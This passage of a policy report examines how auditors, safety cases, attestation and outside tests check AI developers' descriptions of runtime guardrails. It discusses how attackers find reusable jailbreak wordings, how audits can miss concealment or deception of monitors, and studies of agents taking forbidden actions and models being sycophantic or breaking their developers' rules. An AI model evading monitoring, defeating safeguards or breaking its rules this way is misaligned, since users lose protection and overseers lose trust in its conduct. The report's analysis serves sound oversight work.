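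The law can't be the only cause of vagueness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published the month before SB 53 took effect, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The study found that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them. The risk of embarrassment can also discourage companies from being precise. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test, and a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% on that test. xAI said the rule didn't apply to a coding model. Outsiders could see the discrepancy at once because xAI had named the test and the limit.

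SB 53 may also discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk. One objection in the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that the ban on misleading statements gives them a reason to avoid the subject. The duty to publish frameworks and transparency reports limits this, but it doesn't require companies to give frank interviews or add candid paragraphs to system cards, like the one in which OpenAI admitted that its monitoring was inadequate.

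California could respond by specifying what frameworks must contain. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, argues that the lack of such requirements in the law is a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to choose the best safeguards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but wants someone other than the companies to write them. He suggests the independent board that sets American accounting rules as a model.

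*Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer et al., Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks as one of California's early design choices, which it predicts will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. In the approach it describes, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify their claims. This approach depends on detailed frameworks, because an official can check whether a classifier covers all biology traffic but not whether a mitigation is "appropriate".

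The Pieces settlement suggests a way to require detail without dictating safeguards. Texas required the company to explain any error rate it advertised, but didn't set a rate it had to achieve. California could let developers choose their filters but require them to state what each one covers, what triggers it, how they tested it and when. This would answer much of Ball's objection, because officials wouldn't be choosing the technology. It would also make it harder for developers to comply with the law by publishing a thin framework. To encourage companies to disclose failures, the state could reserve its highest penalties for those that hide a shortfall and be more lenient with those that disclose one before release.

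## How auditors check a description against the system

If California required developers to state what each filter covers, someone would still have to compare those statements with the filters. Accountants already do similar work for companies that handle other firms' data. In a System and Organization Controls 2 (SOC 2) audit, a company's managers write a description of their system, and an independent accountant examines both the description and the system.

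### The three questions in a SOC 2 audit

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the rules for these audits. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the description is fair, whether the controls are suitably designed and, in some audits, whether they operated effectively. The company's managers must make a written assertion on the same points. A control is any mechanism or procedure a company relies on to keep its commitments, so a runtime guardrail can be one.

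A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the description and the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how effectively the controls operated over a period, often six or twelve months. It includes the auditor's tests and their results, as AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) shows, so a customer can see what the auditor tested as well as the auditor's opinion. A company that advertises only that it "has SOC 2" doesn't say which type it has. It may also call itself "certified", although the audit produces a report, not a certificate (arc42, *SOC 2*).

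Auditors use one set of criteria for the description and another for the controls, according to a document on the US Department of Labor's website (2022). AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025) explains that managers write the description using the first set, and auditors judge it by the same set. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) highlights two of the nine description criteria, which require a company to disclose its principal commitments to customers and its system incidents. If a firm's main promise is to block nude pictures, the description should include that promise and may also need to include a serious failure to keep it.

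### Auditing one output filter

Suppose the photo-editing firm sells its tool to a company that takes school photographs, and this customer asks for a SOC 2 report. The firm's managers write: "A filter checks every edited picture for nudity before the user sees it. It blocks clear violations and holds doubtful pictures for a trained reviewer, who decides within 24 hours." The auditor would need different evidence for each question:

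| Question | Evidence about the filter |
|---|---|
| Is the description fair? | Live settings for the website, app and API; test pictures sent through each; the record of incidents |
| Is the control suitably designed? | The written definition of nudity; error rates on labelled pictures; reviewers' hours and expected workload; what happens if the filter crashes |
| Did it operate effectively? | Logs for the whole period; random samples of held pictures and of pictures the filter passed; records of outages and changed settings |

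If pictures edited through the API skip the filter, the word "every" is wrong and the description isn't fair. The auditor could discover this in an afternoon by sending the same test picture through all three interfaces.

The design can fail even if nobody makes a mistake. If users edit 40,000 pictures a day and the filter holds 1% of them, reviewers receive 400 a day. At two minutes each, that is more than 13 hours of work. A firm with one reviewer on an eight-hour shift can't keep its 24-hour promise for long.

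To check operating effectiveness, the auditor might draw 60 held pictures at random from a six-month log and compare the time of each decision with what the firm promised. If the firm switched the filter off for a weekend in March, the auditor should be able to see this in the log. The auditor also needs a sample of the pictures the filter let through, because the held pictures can't reveal what it missed.

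The auditor isn't obliged to take that extra sample, because the managers state only that the filter checks every picture, not how many nude pictures it catches. A filter could therefore miss a third of the nude pictures and still operate as described. The auditor could object that such a filter is badly designed, but the criteria for controls concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and none of these headings is about harmful content. A SOC 2 audit is good at catching false statements about coverage and procedure, but it adds little when the description is vague about errors.

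The AICPA is revising both sets of criteria. It is taking comments on the draft criteria for controls until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). In November it also asked for comments on the criteria for descriptions (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). Requiring companies to give the error rates of any filter they rely on would close much of this gap.

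### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

AI companies also advertise certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. The software company DuploCloud announced such a certificate together with a SOC 2 Type 2 audit. According to Trend Hunter's *DuploCloud Completes Its SOC 2 Type II Examination*, the audit assessed controls over a defined period, while the certificate concerns how the company governs AI. The American accreditation body ANAB approved its first certifier for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, a firm that issues the certificates.

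The certificate is evidence that the photo-editing firm has somebody responsible for AI risks and a procedure for assessing them. The firm is therefore more likely to have thought about nude pictures and to notice when its filter gets worse. But the certificate doesn't show that a particular filter exists, which interfaces it covers or how much it misses. The firm could follow its procedure properly, conclude that a miss rate of 30% is acceptable, and keep the certificate.

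A newer scheme adds technical tests. In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched what they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 audit with certification under AIUC-1, a standard that includes retesting AI agents every quarter. Quarterly tests are much better than a single test, but a filter can change substantially in less than three months, as Fable 5's biology filter did.

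### Safety cases

A SOC 2 auditor mainly checks whether a company did what it said. In a safety case, the developer also has to argue that what it did was enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which ties the argument to a given use in a given environment. A safety case for a chatbot's website therefore doesn't automatically cover the same model's API.

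Engineers have long written safety cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect the two. The developer breaks a broad claim, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. The developer should also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence.

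In the example by Clymer and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute helped to write, the main claim is that the AI assistant doesn't raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. To support that, the imaginary developer claims, among other things, that only one route to harm matters, that its tests don't make the safeguards look more effective than they are, that it will correct a growing risk within a month, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

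The claim about the tests shows why the format is useful. During the tests, the developer repairs its safeguards after every three requests that get through, or after 24 hours, but in real use it repairs them only every 24 hours. The hired attackers therefore face stronger safeguards than real ones would, which would normally make the results overstate how well the safeguards work in real use. The developer replies that, in its experts' judgement, a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. A biologist who disagrees knows which sentence to dispute and can see that the claim about the tests depends on it.

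The format also shows how much depends on opinion. "Expert assessment" is the only evidence listed for several claims, including that the test requests resemble what real attackers would ask. The developer also claims that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, based partly on the view that language models can't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The example dates from May 2025, and a developer would have to re-establish this inability for each new model.

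### From test results to an estimate of risk

The hired attackers' results show how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. Clymer and colleagues convert that time into expected damage by asking how many real attackers would persist for so long. Their formula for the yearly risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time they are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference, called the uplift, is the risk that the assistant adds.

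The safeguards enter through p(t). Suppose an attacker with an unprotected assistant makes Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the attacker also needs E(r) days to get past them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the same answers are equally useful either way, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success, only later:

p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

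This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 40 novices try each year, each success does $100 million of damage, and an attacker has no chance of success until the assistant has answered 60 requests and a 5% chance after that. At two requests a day, getting 60 answers takes 30 days. The hired attackers needed another 90 days to get 60 requests past the safeguards. Without an assistant, reaching the same 5% chance takes 150 days.

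| Situation | Days needed | Attackers willing to spend that long | Successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 150 | 2% | 0.04 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 1.00 | $96 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 5% | 0.10 | $6 million |
| After a jailbreak that cuts 90 days to 10 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 | $76 million |

If T is $10 million a year, the developer may release the protected assistant. The developer then keeps testing, and must repair the safeguards or restrict access if someone finds the jailbreak in the last row. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to pass the threshold after a jailbreak defeated all the safeguards, because attackers needed time to finish their projects. A one-month deadline was therefore short enough.

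This reasoning works only for harm that builds up slowly. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify where a few requests can do significant damage. This applies to the photo-editing firm's filter, because one picture can harm the person in it and no grace period would help. They also assume in their simulation that a new jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if someone posts it online.

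The estimate also depends heavily on guesses. If 80 novices try each year instead of 40, the protected assistant's uplift doubles to $12 million and the developer must not release it, even though the safeguards have not changed. Clymer and colleagues describe their estimate as coming from a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think having such a model is generally better than having none. Goemans and colleagues stated the threshold in their template in words because they thought tying test results to a number would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet achieve.

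The $6 million figure deserves little trust, but the jump from $6 million to $76 million is more informative, because a wrong guess about the number of attackers or the damage would change both figures in the same proportion. A developer could reasonably use the model to detect large increases in risk while admitting that the true level is unknown. If the threshold were stated only in words, the developer would have to decide after each new jailbreak whether the risk had become unacceptable, when it had the most reason to say no.

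### What a clean test proves

Auditors often have simpler evidence, such as a test in which the filter made no mistakes. If the filter's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches every harmful case in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest miss rate compatible with a clean result is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n.

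| Harmful cases tested, none missed | The true miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the filter catches all 300 harmful test messages, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of such cases. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6%. In the messaging service described earlier, 800 harmful messages reach the filter each day, so a 1% miss rate would let eight through. If the filter also passed all of 300 harmless test messages, it could still be wrongly blocking up to 1% of the service's 799,200 harmless messages, or nearly 8,000 a day.

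The calculation requires the tests to be independent. If the auditor wrote ten threats and reworded each one 30 times, the filter might catch all 300 because it recognises ten ideas. In the worst case, the 300 tests count as only ten, and the limit is about 26%. The cases must also be a fair sample of what users send. A test with 300 threats in English doesn't measure how well the filter catches threats in Polish.

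Attackers break this second condition on purpose. Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets past the filter. A random test of 300 wordings has a 74% chance of finding none of them, so the filter will probably pass. An attacker who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and can then use it every time and share it with others. The miss rate on that attacker's messages then rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%, even though the filter has not changed.

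More random tests wouldn't solve this, because they would still measure how often a harmful message gets through by chance. For a determined attacker, it is more useful to measure how much time, skill and money it takes to find a wording that works, which is why Clymer and colleagues record hours. That result becomes outdated after release because, as they note, many more people can then search for jailbreaks. If hired attackers find nothing in a month, they have shown only that the safeguards resisted those people for that month.

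### How much access auditors get

The photo-editing firm's auditor can look at the filter's settings. Outside assessors of the most advanced models often can't. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which are meant to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but the proposal is explicit about what each kind of audit would miss:

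| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What can still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions, with classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the system's internals; internal records; interviews with staff | Problems outside the areas sampled; sophisticated fraud |
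| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, processes and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Suppose a developer claims that a classifier checks all biology requests to its best model. At AAL-1, auditors could send biology requests with the classifier on and off and compare the results, but they would largely have to trust the company's claim that customers get the tested version. At AAL-2, they would confirm that the tested and deployed versions match, and could ask the engineers whether any customers are exempt. They might still miss a company that secretly ran an unfiltered version for one large customer.

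In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for advanced AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Many small firms could not afford even the cheapest level, so these audits are realistic for the photo-editing firm's supplier but not for the firm itself.

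Access doesn't help if the auditor examines the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditing a company's best-behaved product and treating it as typical. They also warn of "configuration drift", where a company relaxes a filter's threshold or swaps one classifier for another after the audit while the model stays the same. To address drift, they propose attaching conditions to each finding and letting it lapse automatically when a condition no longer holds. For example, an auditor could write that a miss rate applies to version 3.2 of a filter at its current threshold, and software could withdraw the finding on the day the company changed either one.

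In an October 2026 review, deeper access let METR find new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who delivers bad news may lose a client. According to the audit firm Linford & Co, the SOC 2 auditor will "many times" draft the system description, which the company then reviews. The auditor knows the criteria and may well write more clearly than the managers would, but an auditor who leaves something out of the draft, such as the API, is unlikely to notice the omission during the examination.

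Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before taking a job at a company they audited. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose an official body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

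On 29 September 2026, the White House published an accord with AI companies that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess safety controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from rules favouring accredited ones, but the objection is sound, because under the accord as Desai describes it, a firm could help design a filter and then audit it.

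In December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place. Unlike in a SOC 2 audit, where the criteria exist before the auditor arrives, the companies may still be writing the standards that their auditors will apply.

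Congress could require independent audits of AI models through the proposed FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A legal duty would stop companies from declining audits, but it wouldn't ensure that the audits are good. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluators still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the same group warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a company could show a court or a customer a favourable report on a narrow question as if it covered the whole product. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep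 up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

An auditor who samples logs learns months later whether a filter was on, but technical attestation can immediately give a user proof that it was on for a single answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for AI agents whose developers might falsely advertise a guardrail.

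The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and runs it in an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else. When the program loads, the hardware computes a digital fingerprint of its code. The developer's own agent runs inside the wrapper, so its inputs and outputs have to pass through the guardrail, while its instructions stay secret. For each answer, the hardware signs a document containing the program's fingerprint and another fingerprint of the user's message and the answer. The user checks the signature, computes the expected program fingerprint from the public code, and compares it with the one in the document, which won't match if the developer changed even one line of the guardrail.

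Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of cheating, and the checks caught every attempt: ten with altered guardrail code, 100 with an altered document and 100 with an altered answer. Running the system in the protected area made it about a third slower on average. The server cost $0.192 an hour, over 18 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent. That is affordable for one chatbot but might be a serious expense for a service with millions of users.

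The proof shows that a particular program handled a particular message, not that the guardrail made the right decision. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in the experiment, caught only 54% of the unsafe cases in a set of chatbot conversations, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A user could receive a valid proof with a harmful answer that the guardrail had missed. Jin and colleagues therefore insist that nobody should advertise a proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

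A dishonest developer could also use the guardrail's public code to refine the agent's misleading answers until they got through. A flaw in the wrapper might let the agent bypass the guardrail. Users still have to trust the cloud company whose hardware signs the document. In the experiments, they also had to trust the outside service that ran Llama Guard, because the proof covered the wrapper code that sent text to the service but not the computer that assessed it.

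Many companies keep their filters secret, so they couldn't use this system as it stands. A company could instead show its filter's code to an auditor, who would test it and publish the fingerprint of the version that passed. Users could then confirm that the audited version had checked their messages, because a changed filter would not match the published fingerprint. Users would still need the auditor's figures to know how often that version fails.

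## Whether described safeguards match observed behaviour

An auditor can check whether one description fits one system, but a school choosing among twenty homework helpers needs to know whether a good description is, in general, a sign of a good safeguard. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of this. The available studies each cover part of the question.

### What a direct test would involve

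To test whether written descriptions predict behaviour, researchers would collect the descriptions of several hundred products. Trained readers who did not know how the products behaved would score each description for facts that allow a prediction, such as coverage, triggers and miss rates. A second team would test the same products in the same month, through the interfaces the descriptions cover. It would have to count false positives as well as misses, because otherwise a chatbot that refused everything would look safest.

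The researchers would also have to allow for who made each product. Chae and colleagues found that the text of model cards clusters by developer. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them. A rich and careful company may therefore write better descriptions and also build better filters. These invented figures show how that could mislead a reader:

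| Product | Description score out of 10 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's chatbot | 9 | 4% |
| Company A's coding tool | 7 | 3% |
| Company B's chatbot | 4 | 19% |
| Company B's coding tool | 2 | 18% |

Across the four products, those with better descriptions have far fewer misses, but within each company the better-described product has slightly more. A buyer could use these descriptions to choose a company, but not to choose among its products.

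Statisticians would usually deal with this by fitting an equation such as:

M = a + bS + cK + dE + developer effect + error

Here M is the product's miss rate, S is the score of its description, K is the capability of the model and E is what the company spent on the safeguards. The developer effect is a fixed amount for each company, so b reflects comparisons between products of the same company. If b is clearly below zero, products with better descriptions tend to have lower miss rates, even after accounting for the other terms. Few companies build the most advanced models, and one card often covers several of their products, so the researchers would need many apps from smaller firms to estimate b well.

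A different experiment would measure sufficiency by asking two groups of readers to predict how a product will respond to 100 requests, with only one group given the description. If that group predicts no better than the other, the description is useless for this purpose, however detailed it is. A frank description of a terrible filter would do well in this experiment and badly in the first one.

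### Models tested against their developers' own rules

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents mostly describe what a model should learn in training, not the filters around it, but they contain many specific statements that outsiders can test. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that there is already some evidence on whether models follow such rules, but that it has significant gaps.

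*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers, using 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 generated the test prompts, and the team kept 20 for each statement. For the main measure, each company's own model judged whether the answers from that company's models complied, so the company could not easily object that the judge was biased against it. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Google's figure is the least meaningful, because the rules came from a 2022 research paper on dialogue agents and Google may not have intended them for the models tested. The three figures don't measure how often ordinary users see violations, because the team deliberately kept prompts that drew a mixture of good and bad answers.

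OpenAI later ran a test that was closer to ordinary use, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It used 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. In one, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The model passes if it writes one. GPT-4o followed the rules in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise, so an extra haiku counts as much as a dangerous answer.

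Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules. They call this the first measurement of its kind, although Ahmed and colleagues published theirs 14 months earlier. Their most useful result is that Anthropic's rules are easier to follow. Two Claude models scored 12 and 13 points higher on Anthropic's rules than on OpenAI's, but three models from Google and Meta also scored 8 to 12 points higher, so most of the Claude models' difference comes from the easier rules rather than from Anthropic training its models to follow its own document. After allowing for this, Rhodes and Singer estimated that the Claude models did about three points better on Anthropic's rules and that GPT-4o did about three points worse on OpenAI's, but they couldn't distinguish any of these differences from zero.

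The Claude models broke OpenAI's firmest rules, those with words such as "must", about half as often as GPT-4o did. If this result holds more widely, knowing which company wrote a rule does little to help predict whether a model will follow it, and knowing which model it is helps much more.

Models also differed greatly in how often they broke their own company's firm rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no violations in 88 tests, while GPT-4o had 58 in 160 (36%). Rhodes and Singer also report that GPT-4o failed 70.7% of these rules. This figure is based on the same answers but counts a rule as failed if the model broke it even once in up to four tests, the last of which put the model under pressure. GPT-4o is 16 months older than this version of the Model Spec, so OpenAI couldn't have trained it on that text. On a smaller set of the tests, GPT-5.5, released after the document, broke the rules 32%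 of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-4o.

The choice of judge changed the results as well. Rhodes and Singer used a model from Anthropic to mark all the answers, then had models from Google and OpenAI mark a sample again. The table gives the share of tests in that sample in which each model broke one of its own company's firm rules:

| Company whose model judged | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
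|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google | 22.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 42.5% | 7.4% | 3.7% |

OpenAI's judge was the harshest on every model, including OpenAI's own, so favouritism doesn't explain why GPT-4o did worst. All three judges ranked GPT-4o worst, but their estimates of how often it breaks these rules differ by almost a factor of two.

All this evidence bears only indirectly on runtime guardrails. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content, which is largely what filters exist to stop. They also examined answers straight from the models, so a filter might have stopped some of the bad ones before a ChatGPT user saw them.

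Usage policies are a poorer guide to what a model will do. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a 2026 study, reports on 16 models in scenarios that their providers' policies partly forbid. Every model took some forbidden actions, and nine did so in most runs. The reported rate was 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and 79% for Grok 4.3. A reader who treats a ban as a description of a guardrail could therefore be very wrong, though these results don't make the policies false.

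### Scores for keeping voluntary commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024, using 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

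Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, much as the transparency indices do, although their title suggests a measurement of whether companies kept their word. They acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing any evidence. It may have had good reason not to publish, since explaining exactly how it guards its weights could help a thief. A company could also earn a point with a convincing account of a control that works badly. The scores therefore compare one set of texts with another, and an outsider can't tell from them which companies have better safeguards.

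### How much safeguards differ between systems

Governments and independent groups have measured safeguards themselves. UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023 and found a way past the safeguards of every system it examined. The effort required varied widely. In two tests on biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to get past one system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of another system released six months later.

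Protection also varied within a single system. Safeguards against biological misuse were often much stronger than those against other harms, and some systems answered certain malicious requests even when users made no attempt to trick them. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In one public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

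*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports a similar spread. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four leading models under identical conditions in July and found more than a hundredfold difference in what an attacker would have to spend. It also objects that companies have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. A customer can learn from such a description that a product has improved, but not whether it is better than a competitor's.

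Refusal rate is a common measure, but a developer that reported only this rate could make a system look more cautious than it is. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of biomedical safety in deployed systems, found that several systems withheld complete procedures but gave away useful details. The share of answers with detailed information ranged from under a tenth to nearly two thirds across systems.

Readers can't tell from a list of mechanisms which system is harder to defeat. Two companies could both accurately write that they use "trained refusals, classifiers and continuous monitoring", even if one system took a hundred times as much effort to defeat as the other.

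### When a safeguard covers only some users

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) described how Claude would handle questions about the American midterm elections. People who asked on claude.ai how or where to vote would see a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Anthropic also tested two models with more than 600 questions about the midterms, and they ran a web search 92% and 95% of the time. Anthropic concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information".

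Six months later, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported much less reassuring results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The nonprofit, which Gardner founded, had commissioned a test of seven AI services. Researchers asked them popular questions, worded exactly as in Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

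Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, according to NPR's November article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. This is consistent with the April text, which described the banner as a feature of claude.ai and said that Claude could find recent information "when web search is enabled". The testers replied that they got comparable results on the web interface. If so, inactive safeguards can't explain most of the errors. Separate error rates for the two interfaces would help to settle the dispute.

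Another, simpler explanation is that Anthropic measured how often Claude searched, and a model can search and still give the wrong deadline. If Claude also searched for 92% of the questions in October, then even if it got all of the other 8% wrong, 25 of its 33 wrong answers per hundred questions would have come after a search. Anthropic's figure could therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to whether Claude's answers were right.

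According to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, OpenAI arranged to get information on voting and registration from Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote, but Anthropic used the same organisation for its banners. A reader might have guessed that a chatbot with a reliable source for its answers would make fewer mistakes than one with a link beside them, and ChatGPT did make fewer. Two products are too few to show that the source was the reason.

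The services refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English. In Anthropic's child-safety tests, Claude Fable 5.1 did worse through the API than on claude.ai.

### When conversations get long

Some safeguards work in the conditions a developer tests but weaken in others. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This matters especially for people in crisis, who may confide in a chatbot for hours or return to it for weeks. A tester who sends a single message about suicide might see a referral to a crisis line every time, while someone hundreds of messages into a conversation might not get one. If a developer reported only the first result, the report would be accurate but would mislead a worried parent.

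Short tests are still a fair guide to which models behave better. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, compared 15 models' violations at the start of a conversation with their violations in longer ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. A short test doesn't measure how much any model gets worse in longer conversations, because every model could deteriorate badly without changing the ranking.

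User pressure also affects models differently. In Rhodes and Singer's experiment, GPT-4o's compliance score was 21 points lower on adversarial requests than on plain ones, while the two Claude models' scores did not fall. A reader couldn't have predicted this from the scores on plain requests alone.

### When the product changes

An update can make an accurate description of a product inaccurate. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic (more likely to flatter users and agree with them), which went against OpenAI's published rules. Ahmed and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted feedback signals, and that it disclosed more about its tests of behaviour only much later. A user who had read the rules in March could not have known that they now described the model less accurately.

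Users noticed sycophancy because it affected ordinary conversations, but they might never notice a change to a filter that acts once in ten thousand messages. Ahmed and colleagues also cite research showing that companies may run compressed versions of a model without disclosing it. An outsider who tests a model under its published name could then get results for a slightly different version.

Changes can also make a description too pessimistic, as when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter.

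### When the claim was never true

In the cases so far, the developer's statement was accurate for some interface, conversation length or earlier version. Other claims may never have been true under any conditions. The Federal Trade Commission alleged this about the bullying filter that the messaging app NGL advertised. If the allegation was right, listing the covered interfaces or the date of testing would not have made the claim accurate. The same would be true of OpenAI's promise of "constant oversight" if California proves its allegation that the company lacked it.

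Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a described safeguard is missing or just works badly. If a bullying filter misses nine messages in ten, a tester who sends 20 bullying messages has about a 12% chance of getting all of them through, and might then conclude that no filter exists. Investigators who can demand internal records can check whether there is one.

### When outside tests support the developer

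Outside tests sometimes support what developers write, as SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra's production safeguards did. In July, FAR.AI found no reusable way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it says this doesn't certify either model as secure because it tried a limited set of attacks. The result fits Anthropic's later claim that Fable 5.1's hacking filter is very hard to defeat, although that claim concerned a newer version and only one kind of harm.

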